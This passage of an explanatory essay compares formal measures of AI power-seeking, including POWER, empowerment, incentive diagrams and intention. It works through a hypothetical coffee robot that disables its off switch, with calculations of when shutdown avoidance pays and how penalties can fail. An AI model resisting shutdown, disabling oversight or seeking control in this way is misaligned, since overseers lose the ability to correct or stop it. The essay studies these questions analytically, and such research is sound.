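Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In another of the examples, the grid contains a box that the agent can push. If the agent's sensors register only its own position, the box doesn't affect its empowerment. If they also register the box's position, its empowerment is higher near the box, because it can end up on the same square with the box in different places. Its ability to move things is the same in both cases, but the added sensing lets it detect more of its effects.

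Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death, so a machine built to maximise empowerment would avoid being destroyed even if it felt no fear. Such a machine would be seeking power for its own sake, but empowerment can also be used to measure the position of a machine that doesn't seek it.

### Where the two measures disagree

The cleaning robot is enough to show a difference between them.

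| The robot's situation | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER as γ approaches 1 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| In the kitchen, with a balcony it must leave at once | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1 bit |
| In the kitchen, with a study where it can stay | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 bit |

Empowerment gives the balcony and the study the same score because, starting from each, the robot could be in either of two places after any number of steps. This score doesn't reflect that the robot can't stay on the balcony. POWER does, because the robot would lose reward by having to leave.

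In an appendix, Turner and colleagues compare environments that offer an agent the same destinations but different routes. Suppose a robot enters a building with two corridors, each leading to a different room, where the robot then stays. In a second building, each corridor leads to both rooms. In both buildings, the robot can reach either corridor after one step and either room after two, so it has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. But if its goal rewards the left corridor and the right room, it can get both rewards only in the second building. With uniformly drawn rewards and γ = 0.5, its POWER at the entrance is about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

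Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead it looks, and Turner and colleagues show that its value may never converge as that number grows. Suppose a robot in a hall can go to either of two rooms but must return to the hall on the next step. Its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit over one step, 0 bits over two, and 1 bit again over three. POWER depends on a discount rate, γ, instead, but it approaches a single value as γ approaches 1, which for this hall is 7/12.

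Turner and colleagues accept that a different version of empowerment could deal with these cases by counting whole routes instead of final states. The robot would then have 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use such a version and find a problem it doesn't solve. They calculate empowerment over three steps for a person who has one of four possible goals and is assisted by a machine. The machine can block all four goals and let the person play with a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the machine can freeze the switches and let the person achieve any of the four goals. That allows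 only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so empowerment is higher when the machine blocks every goal.

Whether POWER avoids this mistake depends on the distribution of goals. If every arrangement of the switches gets its own random reward, a patient person has a POWER of 128/129 with the board and only 5/6 with the four goals. The four goals are more useful, but they give the person a higher POWER only if the distribution is limited to goals the person might plausibly have.

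*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from a list of goals. It estimates how likely a person would be to achieve each goal if they tried, then combines the estimates into a score in bits. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of four goals they choose has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however many useless switches there are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared a ranking based on this score with a ranking by empowerment in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. The average correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. Every outcome in these environments counted as a goal, so there were no useless switches to make the rankings differ.

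Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, writes that his measure "seems better than" empowerment. That seems right for predicting what an agent with a goal will do, because the states it passes through and how soon it reaches them affect how well it meets that goal. Empowerment is more useful when nobody knows what the goals might be. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that researchers have already used empowerment to measure the power of language-model agents.

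### Lists of states and unused options

Both measures start from somebody's list of states, and a more detailed list can raise the score without giving the agent any new abilities. If we describe the study as eight separate squares instead of one room, the cleaning robot has nine places to choose from. With a separate random reward for each, its POWER rises from 2/3 towards 9/10 as γ approaches 1. For empowerment, Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent's sensors recorded every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would count as a different result, and its empowerment would be equally high everywhere.

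POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues observe that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They illustrate this with an environment where the agent can go left to two resting places that are easy to find, or right to three, two of which it can reach only by choosing one exact action for each. The number of actions it must choose from is a one followed by ten billion zeros.

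When rewards are drawn uniformly and γ is close to 1, POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two hidden places. Going right then leads it to a single place worth 1/2 on average, so it has more power on the left.

Turner and colleagues therefore define another version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. At the starting point, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy places, and would score 5/6 if it knew how to reach all five. In this version, an agent can gain power by learning about its environment, even if it stays where it is.

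## When does an action count as seeking power rather than happening to gain it?

Someone who inherits a fortune gains power without seeking it. A robot can do the same if it rolls through an open door and finds twice as many rooms on the other side. POWER and empowerment can show that the robot has gained power, but not whether it went through the door to gain it. The reason matters because, if someone closes the door, a machine that seeks power as a means to a goal will look for another way to get it.

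### Counting only effects

Turner and colleagues classify actions by where they lead. Action a seeks more POWER than action a′ if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much:

E[POWER(state after a)] ≥ E[POWER(state after a′)].

Power-seeking is therefore relative to an alternative. In the paper's example, "live and keep some options open" seeks more power than dying and keeping none.

Suppose the cleaning robot is in a hall with two one-way doors. The left door leads to the kitchen with the balcony, where POWER is 0.61 at γ = 0.5. The right door gives the robot an even chance of reaching the kitchen with the study, where POWER is 0.67, or falling downstairs and shutting down for good, where POWER is 0.50. The right door averages 0.58, so going left seeks more POWER. If γ is 1, both doors average 7/12. Equal averages satisfy the definition, so each action then counts as seeking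 more POWER than the other, which doesn't match the normal use of "seek".

The robot's reason for going left doesn't affect whether the action counts as seeking POWER. It might be fetching something from the kitchen, or a bad wheel might be pulling it to the left. In the environment where two of the resting places on the right are almost impossible to find, an agent that picks its first action at random goes right half the time. When γ is close to 1, it counts as seeking more POWER each time it goes right, even though it has no information about what is there.

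Turner and colleagues had a good reason to leave motives out of their definition. If "seeking POWER" meant doing whatever serves your goal, it would be trivial that agents with goals seek POWER. Under their definition it isn't trivial, and they give an environment where, for most goals, the best step leads to less POWER. An agent can step north, to a state from which it can settle in any of three places, or north-east, to a state from which it can settle in only two of them. With uniformly drawn rewards and γ = 1, the north state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-east state 2/3. But stepping north-east is best for two-thirds of the reward functions, because going north is a detour for those goals.

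### Following the arrows

An agent seeks power as a means only if its choice affects its power and its power affects something it is trying to achieve. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents such connections in a causal influence diagram. The diagram has one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for its utility (whatever it is trying to maximise), and a third for other facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects.

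One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts and gets its utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on. For instance, a more emotional user may be easier to predict. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on her opinions if changing only its decision's effect on them, while leaving the decision's other effects as they were, would change the expected number of clicks. Formally, this must hold for every optimal policy.

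Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. When such a chain exists, some but not all sets of numbers will produce the incentive. The recommender's designers could break the chain, and so remove the incentive, by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Its posts might still change what she thinks, but only as a side effect, because its utility would no longer depend on her new opinions.

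An agent might also benefit from control that it has no way to get. The recommender would benefit from choosing the user's *original* opinions, but no arrow runs from its decision to those opinions, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

In the coffee robot's diagram, the decision about the off switch affects whether the switch works, which affects whether the robot stays on, which affects whether the coffee arrives. The diagram therefore allows for an incentive to control the switch. Another arrow runs directly from the decision to the utility, because disabling the switch takes some effort. You need numbers to tell whether the robot has this incentive and whether it is strong enough to act on.

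### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose that delivering the coffee has a utility of 1, that there is a 10% chance that someone switches the robot off first, and that disabling the switch reduces utility by 0.02. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it will certainly deliver the coffee, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. An optimal robot therefore disables the switch, but small changes to the situation can reverse this choice.

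| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disable |
| Another robot would finish the delivery | 1.00 | 0.98 | Leave |
| Disabling costs 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Leave |
| Disabling costs 0.15 and the risk is 20% | 0.80 | 0.85 | Disable |
| The coffee has already arrived (further utility only) | 0 | −0.02 | Leave |

In general, let p be the chance that someone switches the robot off, c the cost of disabling the switch, and r the chance that somebody else delivers the coffee if the robot can't. Leaving the switch alone gives (1 − p) + pr, and disabling it gives 1 − c, so disabling is better when

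p(1 − r) > c.

With a 10% risk and a cost of 0.02, the robot should leave the switch alone if the backup is more than 80% reliable.

Stuart Russell's claim that the robot must disable its switch, however small the risk, holds when c and r are both zero, because the condition is then p > 0. If disabling the switch lowers the robot's payoff by 0.02, a 1% chance that someone will use the switch doesn't justify disabling it.

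The objections in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* can all be put in these terms. LeCun's remark that the motive disappears once the coffee arrives corresponds to the last row of the table. Zador's worry about retaliation adds another way for the robot to fail. If disabling the switch provokes people into stopping the robot with probability q, the robot gets 0.98 − q, so it should disable the switch only if q is below 8%.

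LeCun also wanted safeguard terms in the objective, such as a penalty for disabling the switch, which would raise c. If the penalty brings c to 0.15, it deters the robot when the risk of being switched off is 10%, but not when it is 20%. So a modest penalty stops working when people become more likely to use the switch, which is when they most need it. A penalty above 1 would work at any level of risk, because the robot never has more than one delivery to lose. To set a large enough penalty for a machine with more at stake, the designers would have to know the most it could gain by disabling the switch. They would also have to penalise other ways of staying on, such as hiding from whoever has the switch.

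Under Turner and colleagues' definition, disabling the switch seeks more POWER than leaving it alone in every row. Suppose that shutdown is permanent and that a robot still running can choose between the kitchen and the study. At a 10% risk of shutdown, leaving the switch alone gives an average POWER of (0.9 × 2/3) + (0.1 × 1/2) = 0.65, and disabling it gives 0.67. This holds even when the robot has no use for the extra POWER, because POWER is an average over many goals and does not depend on what this robot wants.

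The instrumental control incentive depends more closely on the robot's own utility. If another robot would finish the delivery, the state of the switch doesn't affect that utility, so there is no incentive to control it. If disabling the switch would reduce the robot's utility by 0.15, the robot leaves it alone and has an expected utility of 0.90. The incentive remains, because the expected utility would be 1.00 if the switch stopped working without that reduction.

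People often have an incentive of this kind without acting on it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. As with Gallow's example of becoming a billionaire, you can't predict what the agent will do until you weigh the incentive against everything else it values, and the inequality expresses that comparison for the robot.

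### Would the robot still do it?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for an agent to act in order to bring something about. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

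The same test works for the coffee robot, which disables its switch for an expected value of 0.98. If the switch were guaranteed to fail anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 1.00, and the robot would have no reason to disable it. We can conclude that the robot acted to make the switch fail. If the coffee were guaranteed instead, leaving the switch alone would again be worth 1.00, so the broken switch was only a means to the coffee. Ward and colleagues also use a coffee robot as an example, and under their definition it intends every necessary step of its plan, from getting the beans to resisting shutdown.

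An agent can disable an off switch by accident if it doesn't know what its action will do. Suppose a cable blocks a robot's only path to the coffee, and moving it reduces the robot's reward by 0.02. The cable also powers the off switch, but the robot doesn't know that. It expects a reward of 0.88 if it moves the cable and 0 if it doesn't. The robot gains power without seeking it, because it would move the cable to reach the coffee even if the switch were certain to fail anyway.

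If the robot does know that the cable powers the switch, it has two reasons to move the cable, which are to clear its path and to disable the switch. Moving the cable is now worth 0.98. If you clear the path for it, leaving the cable alone is worth only 0.90, so the robot still pulls the cable. It also pulls the cable if you break the switch but leave the path blocked. Leaving the cable alone becomes the better choice, at 1.00, only if you do both. The simplest definition would therefore imply that the robot intended neither result. To avoid this, Ward and colleagues allow a set of outcomes to explain an action together, as long as no smaller set would be enough. Their example is a woman who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good and pay less tax, but who wouldn't give for only one of those reasons.

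Their final version also accounts for chance. In nine runs out of ten, nobody was going to use the switch, so the robot would have stayed on whatever it did. It intentionally keeps itself on only in the tenth run. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intentionally cause something that it believes would happen anyway, so the heir who gets his fortune whatever he does doesn't count as seeking power.

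Intention and instrumental control incentives require the same chain of arrows, but intention also depends on what the agent chooses. When disabling the switch carries a penalty of 0.15, the robot still has an incentive to control the switch. However, the robot doesn't intend to disable the switch, because it has chosen to leave it alone.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Both definitions assume that we know what the agent is maximising, which we usually don't. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version based only on behaviour, in which researchers guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept going right, so getting the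 coin wasn't enough to explain why it went there. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end of the level when it found a coin in front of it.

The behavioural version gives the same answers as the original if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever we change, and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems can change their behaviour for other reasons. For example, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. A test of power-seeking could go wrong in the same way, because telling a machine that a backup will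 finish its task might also remind it that people want to be able to switch it off.

### When power serves no other goal

Now suppose that another robot is certain to deliver the coffee, that there are no more errands, and that engineers will dismantle the first robot afterwards. If the first robot knows all this and still gives up 0.02 to disable the switch, the coffee can't be its reason. It may be seeking control intrinsically, meaning for its own sake. If having a disabled switch is worth 0.05 to it, disabling the switch gives 1 − 0.02 + 0.05 = 1.03, compared with 1.00 for leaving it alone. You could estimate how much the robot values control by raising the amount it must give up until it stops disabling the switch, which here would happen at 0.05.

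It's hard to show that power serves no other goal, because power is useful for so many goals. A robot that disables its off switch when today's coffee is safe may be trying to ensure it can make coffee tomorrow. It may not believe what you told it about the backup, or it may be following a habit from training that it can't adjust.

In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Alexander Turner argues that training might lead an AI system to prefer power for its own sake, as well as for what it can do with it. Many of the tasks that AI systems are trained to complete require gaining money, access or computing power, so training repeatedly rewards gaining power. One commenter answered that such a preference is hard to tell apart from an ordinary instrumental drive. An agent that keeps some savings, or buys a little extra computing power to be safe, is behaving sensibly even if it can't say what the reserve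 is for. The commenter added that every agent has to stop deliberating eventually and act. Muscles simply contract when signaled, but their movements still serve the person's goals. According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner replied that the circuits he had in mind wouldn't be carrying out part of a larger plan, and that the agent as a whole would want power.

A single cautious act could come from a machine that wants power only as a means to its goal or from one that wants power for its own sake. You can tell them apart by securing the goal in another way, such as by providing a backup robot. This removes the first machine's motive for seeking power, but not the second's.

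Some evidence suggests that training can turn a means into an end. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system trained on most of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake, since any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. But a system that can explain a mistake may still make it.

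| Kind of power-seeking | What the robot does | Observation that tells it apart | Does it require a feeling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Moves a cable out of its way and happens to disable the switch | It leaves the cable alone when there is another clear path, even though the switch works | No |
| Instrumental | Disables the switch to make sure the coffee arrives | It leaves the switch alone when another robot will finish the delivery | No |
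| Intrinsic | Disables the switch for the sake of control | It still pays to disable the switch when no other goal benefits | No |

"Accidental power-seeking" counts as seeking only in Turner and colleagues' sense, since the robot isn't trying to gain power. Intrinsic power-seeking comes closest to human ambition, and in people a feeling such as enjoying command may well cause it. In a machine, a term in the reward function can have the same effect, whether or not the machine enjoys power.

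## Do most goals make it best to keep options open?

The coffee robot disables its off switch because of the goal we gave it. If its reward came from being switched off, it would leave the switch alone. So you can't predict from this one example what a machine with an unknown goal will do. To study goals in general, Turner and colleagues take a goal, reassign its rewards to different states in every possible way, and count how often it is best to keep options open. They prove that, in environments that meet certain conditions, keeping options open is best at least as often as closing them off. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that the count predicts what a real machine will do, and Turner has since expressed doubts of his own.

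### Six ways to assign three rewards

Suppose the cleaning robot is in a hall. It can shut itself down for good, or it can go down a corridor and settle in either the kitchen or the study. It will stay in its final state for so long that only that state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states, one to each.

| Off | Kitchen | Study | Best final state |
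|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Study |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Study |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |

Shutting down is best in two cases and staying on is best in four. Being off gets the top reward as often as either room does, but staying on is best more often because it leads to two of the three final states. If the robot could settle in any of nine rooms, shutting down would be best in only one case in ten.

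Turner's online explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, has an example from noughts and crosses. At one point in the game, five of the available moves end it at once, while a sixth keeps five other final positions within reach. If each final position gets a random reward, regardless of who wins, the sixth move is best half the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A player who knew only that the rewards were random would therefore do well to keep the game going.

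### Letting the assignments vote

Turner and colleagues generalise this by starting from any reward function and listing every version of it that you get by moving the same rewards to different states. They call this list the reward function's *orbit*, and they compare what happens next to an election. Each version votes for staying on if that is better, votes for shutting down if *that* is better, and abstains if there is a tie. Staying on passes the test if, whichever reward function you start from,

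number of votes for staying on ≥ number of votes for shutting down.

This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that something holds for "most" reward functions. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even if staying on and shutting down are each better in the same number of versions. Suppose all three final states have the same reward. Moving the rewards around changes nothing, so there is only one version, and neither choice is better in it. If two of the states have a reward of 1 and the other has 0, there are three versions. Staying on is better in one of them, and in the other two the robot can get a reward of 1 either way.

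Comparing reward functions across an orbit also handles the one that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, which makes shutdown the most powerful state by the POWER formula. Its orbit contains the versions made by swapping rewards between states, including one that rewards only the kitchen and another that rewards only the study, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for two of the three reward functions.

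Shutting down can never be strictly best in more versions than staying on. In any version where shutting down is strictly best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen gives the kitchen the highest reward, so staying on becomes best. Repeating the swap restores the original version, so each version that favors shutting down is matched with a different version that favors staying on. If the rewards are all different, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the study gives a second match, which is why the table shows four versions that favor staying on and two that favor shutting down.

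### More options, more POWER

The general theorems use the same swap, but on whole futures instead of single states. A future here is a record of how much time the robot spends in each state, with later visits counting less according to the discount rate. Some futures can be ignored because another is always at least as good. For example, a robot that can stay in either the kitchen or the study never does better by going back and forth than by staying in the room with the higher reward.

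Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, A and B. Suppose that swapping the labels on some pairs of states turns every future worth considering from B into a future available from A. Now take any distribution over reward functions and consider every version of it made by permuting which states get which rewards. At every discount rate, at least as many of these versions give A more POWER as give B more. If A also offers a worthwhile future that B can't match, then for some distributions, more versions favor A than favor B.

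A robot can start in one of two kitchens. The first has a balcony that the robot must leave at once, and the second has a study where it can stay. From the first kitchen, the robot can stay put or go back and forth to the balcony. If we swap the two kitchens' labels, and swap "balcony" with "study", both futures become possible from the second kitchen. There the robot can also settle in the study, so the second kitchen never loses the vote. This agrees with the POWER scores of 0.61 for the first kitchen and 0.67 for the second at a discount rate of 0.5. Those scores assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Swapping such rewards between states leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so there is only one voter, and the proposition directly implies that the second kitchen has at least as much POWER as the first.

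Proposition 6.9 compares actions. Suppose the robot is in a hall with a door to each kitchen, and the futures behind the right-hand door contain a copy of those behind the left-hand one. Going right then tends to seek at least as much POWER as going left, if the robot can't return to the hall after going left. Going right also tends to be optimal, if the robot can reach the places behind the doors only by choosing one of those doors. Both results hold at every discount rate.

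The copy has to match step by step, which is a demanding condition. Our corridor example doesn't meet it, because the robot reaches the "off" state in one step but needs two to reach a room. At γ = 0.5, the corridor's reward matters a lot. Suppose we leave the hall's reward alone and assign rewards of 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0 to the other four states in all 24 possible ways. Shutting down is best in 14 cases and going on is best in 10. Most of these rewards are high, so being off is usually quite good already, while going on may mean passing through a corridor with a low reward. With γ close to 1, the corridor's reward hardly matters, and going on is best in 16 cases.

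*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a similar but more extreme case, in which rewards are again mostly high. At one discount rate, a step that leaves the agent with no further choices has about a 91% chance of being optimal.

### When the far future counts fully

For more realistic environments, Turner and colleagues drop the step-by-step matching and consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Temporary events, like crossing a corridor, don't affect that average. It depends only on the pattern the agent finally settles into, such as staying in the kitchen for ever or moving between the kitchen and the balcony for ever.

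Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, and the remaining worthwhile patterns share no states with either set, then ending up in the larger set is best for at least as many goals as ending up in the smaller one. This holds however different the routes to the two sets are.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state. If the robot can reach at least two states where it could remain for ever, then for any one of them, ending up elsewhere is best for at least as many reward functions in each orbit as ending up there. If it can reach a third such state, ending up elsewhere is best for strictly more reward functions in some orbits.

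The corollary applies to shutdown just as it does to any other state where a robot could remain forever, such as standing idle in the middle of the kitchen floor. But the robot can cross the middle of the floor on its way to somewhere better, while it can't leave permanent shutdown. To end up anywhere else, it has to avoid being shut down at all.

### Pac-Man without the score

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but remove the score. In the position they describe, a player who goes left runs into a ghost, which leads to a "game over" screen that never changes. A player who goes the other way can still reach thousands of long-run patterns.

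We can assign rewards to the game's states in any way we like. Some reward functions give that particular "game over" screen enough reward that the best move is to go left and die. But the corollary implies that going left can't be the best move under most reward functions. Most of these functions have nothing to do with eating dots.

This result is about avoiding one death and doesn't show that the player will try to live as long as possible. In Turner and colleagues' setup, the "game over" state records the final position, so dying in a different corner produces a different state. A player whose reward function favours a later death in the top right corner will avoid the ghost on the left and then seek out another. If every death led to the same blank screen, as the explainer supposes, avoiding that screen would mean avoiding death altogether.

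The proofs need a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them, rewards that can be rearranged among those states, and an agent that always chooses optimally. They don't assume that the agent feels fear, enjoys being in charge or has an instinct for survival. Some of the reward functions they count even give the agent a negative reward for every moment it stays alive. Two machines with the same rewards would have the same optimal policies even if only one of them felt anything. Zador and LeCun could accept all of this, since the theorems don't claim that the machine has a drive to dominate.

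Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase removes options, because the robot can't put it back together. For most reward functions it is therefore better not to break the vase straight away, for the same reason that it is better for the robot to avoid being switched off.

### Limits of the theorems

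The theorems cover environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows what state it is in. A real robot rarely does. For example, it may not know that someone in the next room is about to switch it off. The theorems also assume optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman trained systems seldom follow optimal policies in complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the approach to agents that don't choose optimally.

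Chance can keep two parts of an environment from matching exactly. If the robot skids into the wrong room 10% of the time on the left and 11% of the time on the right, the two sides are nearly but not exactly alike. Turner and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Their theorems don't rule out that a difference of one percentage point would eliminate the tendency to keep options open, though that would be surprising.

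They also don't show how large the majority is. In general, they guarantee only that at least half of the versions agree, counting ties as agreement. Turner and colleagues suspect that complex environments create stronger incentives because their parts can be matched up in more ways, but they leave open whether a million such matchings would guarantee a bigger majority than one.

An action can also give an agent more POWER without being the best route for most goals. In the earlier example, stepping north gave the agent more POWER by keeping a third resting place within reach, but it was a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals that gain a lot from the extra resting place can raise it even if most goals don't gain. The theorems give a clearer answer at a fork where the two actions lead to separate sets of resting places, one of which contains a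 copy of the other. There, the action leading to the larger set tends both to give the agent more POWER and to be optimal in the long run. Turner and colleagues think forks like this are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates that whether an action helps with most goals depends on the agent's abilities. If you had to travel as fast as possible to a random point on Earth, you would probably start by driving to the nearest airport. But if you had a private jet outside that could land anywhere, you wouldn't need the airport.

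Turner and colleagues only conjecture that machines will take resources from us, though people often cite their paper as proof. They write that, "extrapolating from our results", they expect optimal policies to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. Their model contains only one agent and treats any people as part of how the environment responds. They say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why an agent that seeks POWER would disempower others. The paper opens with Marvin Minsky's story of a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computers. They don't prove that this would happen, and they warn readers that they have not shown that superintelligent machines will seek power.

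### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the counting argument to undermine its own conclusion. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The machine can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. There it only does something harmless, like counting sheep.

The robot could settle in any of 100 places: the kitchen, the study or one of 98 states in Dreamland. If the rewards are all different, the best place is in Dreamland for 98% of the ways of assigning them. The reasoning that led Turner and colleagues to expect machines to avoid shutdown should therefore lead us to expect this robot to go to Dreamland.

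Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two bad options. One is to accept that machines would choose Dreamland, in which case we can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. The other is to say a sophisticated machine would notice that all these states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer. But he argues that if 98 sheep-counting states deserve no more weight than one "off" state, we can learn little from the number of states about whether a machine will avoid being off.

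Building a Dreamland wouldn't attract the coffee robot, however many sheep it contained, because there is no coffee at any of them. The reward functions that do favour Dreamland include one that gives reward only at sheep number 57, and no one is likely to build a machine with that goal. So the second option is more believable, and it weakens the theorem as a forecast. Before you can count, you have to decide which states differ in ways that might matter to a machine's goal, and the answer depends heavily on that decision. POWER has the same problem, since describing the study as eight squares instead of one room raises the kitchen's score.

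Dreamland is a weaker objection to Omohundro's original reasoning, which didn't involve counting states. His chess robot can't play chess in Dreamland or when it is off, so it has the same reason to avoid both.

### Goals the machine might have had

Thorstad's other main objection is that you can't predict what a particular machine will do from facts about rearranged goals. He describes an agent that values being shut down at 3, two places on the left at 2 each, two places on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent will shut itself down. If the value of shutdown is swapped with that of a place on the right, the agent will go right instead, and if it is swapped with that of a place on the left, the agent will go left. But the agent acts on the values it has, and machines with the rearranged values may never exist.

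Thorstad considers the objection that this agent may want to shut down only by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment would have given it one of the rearranged goals. He answers with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped, he would be a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have turned out like that. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values make some crime the best choice, but listing more crimes doesn't raise his chance of becoming a criminal. He says much the same about a machine that has learned its values from reasonably good training, even if the training is far from perfect.

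Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They observe in a footnote that they count every version of a reward function equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They present the result as a guide for someone who has no other information. If you know only that a machine maximises something, you have no reason to think that being off scores higher than being in the kitchen, so it is reasonable to start by treating the possible assignments alike. They add that we normally do have information, because designers try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

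That is a sensible reading of the theorem, but it makes the result much less informative about the machines people actually build. When designers make a mistake, they usually produce a goal that is close to the one they intended but goes wrong in a particular way, rather than a random rearrangement of it. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head when researchers rewarded it for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes.

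We would like to know how many of the goals a machine might plausibly end up with make it best to avoid shutdown. That share could be smaller than the theorem suggests, since designers can reward a machine for shutting down when asked. It could also be larger. Suppose a robot's job is to deliver coffee to one of ten offices, and we don't know which. It can't do any of these ten jobs while it is off, so all ten goals favour staying on until the coffee arrives, if staying on carries no penalty. We can tell this from the ten jobs themselves, without rearranging any rewards.

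### Turner's later reservations

Turner (2022) wrote in his dissertation that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most goals it could have would conflict with ours. Eleven months later, he added a note to the top of his explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". (Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to.) He expected the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his later work on what rewards do.

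He complains that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of reward functions. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, and the agent chooses whatever gets the most reward. In reinforcement learning, developers use rewards to adjust a system after it has acted, and the trained system pursues whatever goals those adjustments produced. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for getting coins but learned to head right. Rearranging the rewards in the developers' reward function therefore doesn't necessarily rearrange the trained system's goals.

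You could still apply the theorems to whatever goal the system has acquired, provided that it chooses the best means to that goal. But you would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and counting the possible goals is a poor way to find out. Suppose you train a neural network on a thousand addition problems. An enormous number of rules give the right answers to those problems and wrong answers to nearly all others, while very few rules add correctly. Networks can learn to add, which they would almost never do if training picked among these rules at random.

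Turner makes a broader version of this point in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He is replying to the argument that the danger lies in the plans themselves, because most plans that would achieve something very hard, such as a major scientific advance, would also be disastrous for people. Turner agrees that the world determines which plans would work and how much less likely a machine is to succeed if it considers only safe ones, but he says it doesn't determine which plan the machine picks. One machine might take the plan most likely to succeed, while another facing the same choice might reject that plan as dangerous and keep looking. By "psychology" he means anything that affects how a system works out its next action, so the word doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

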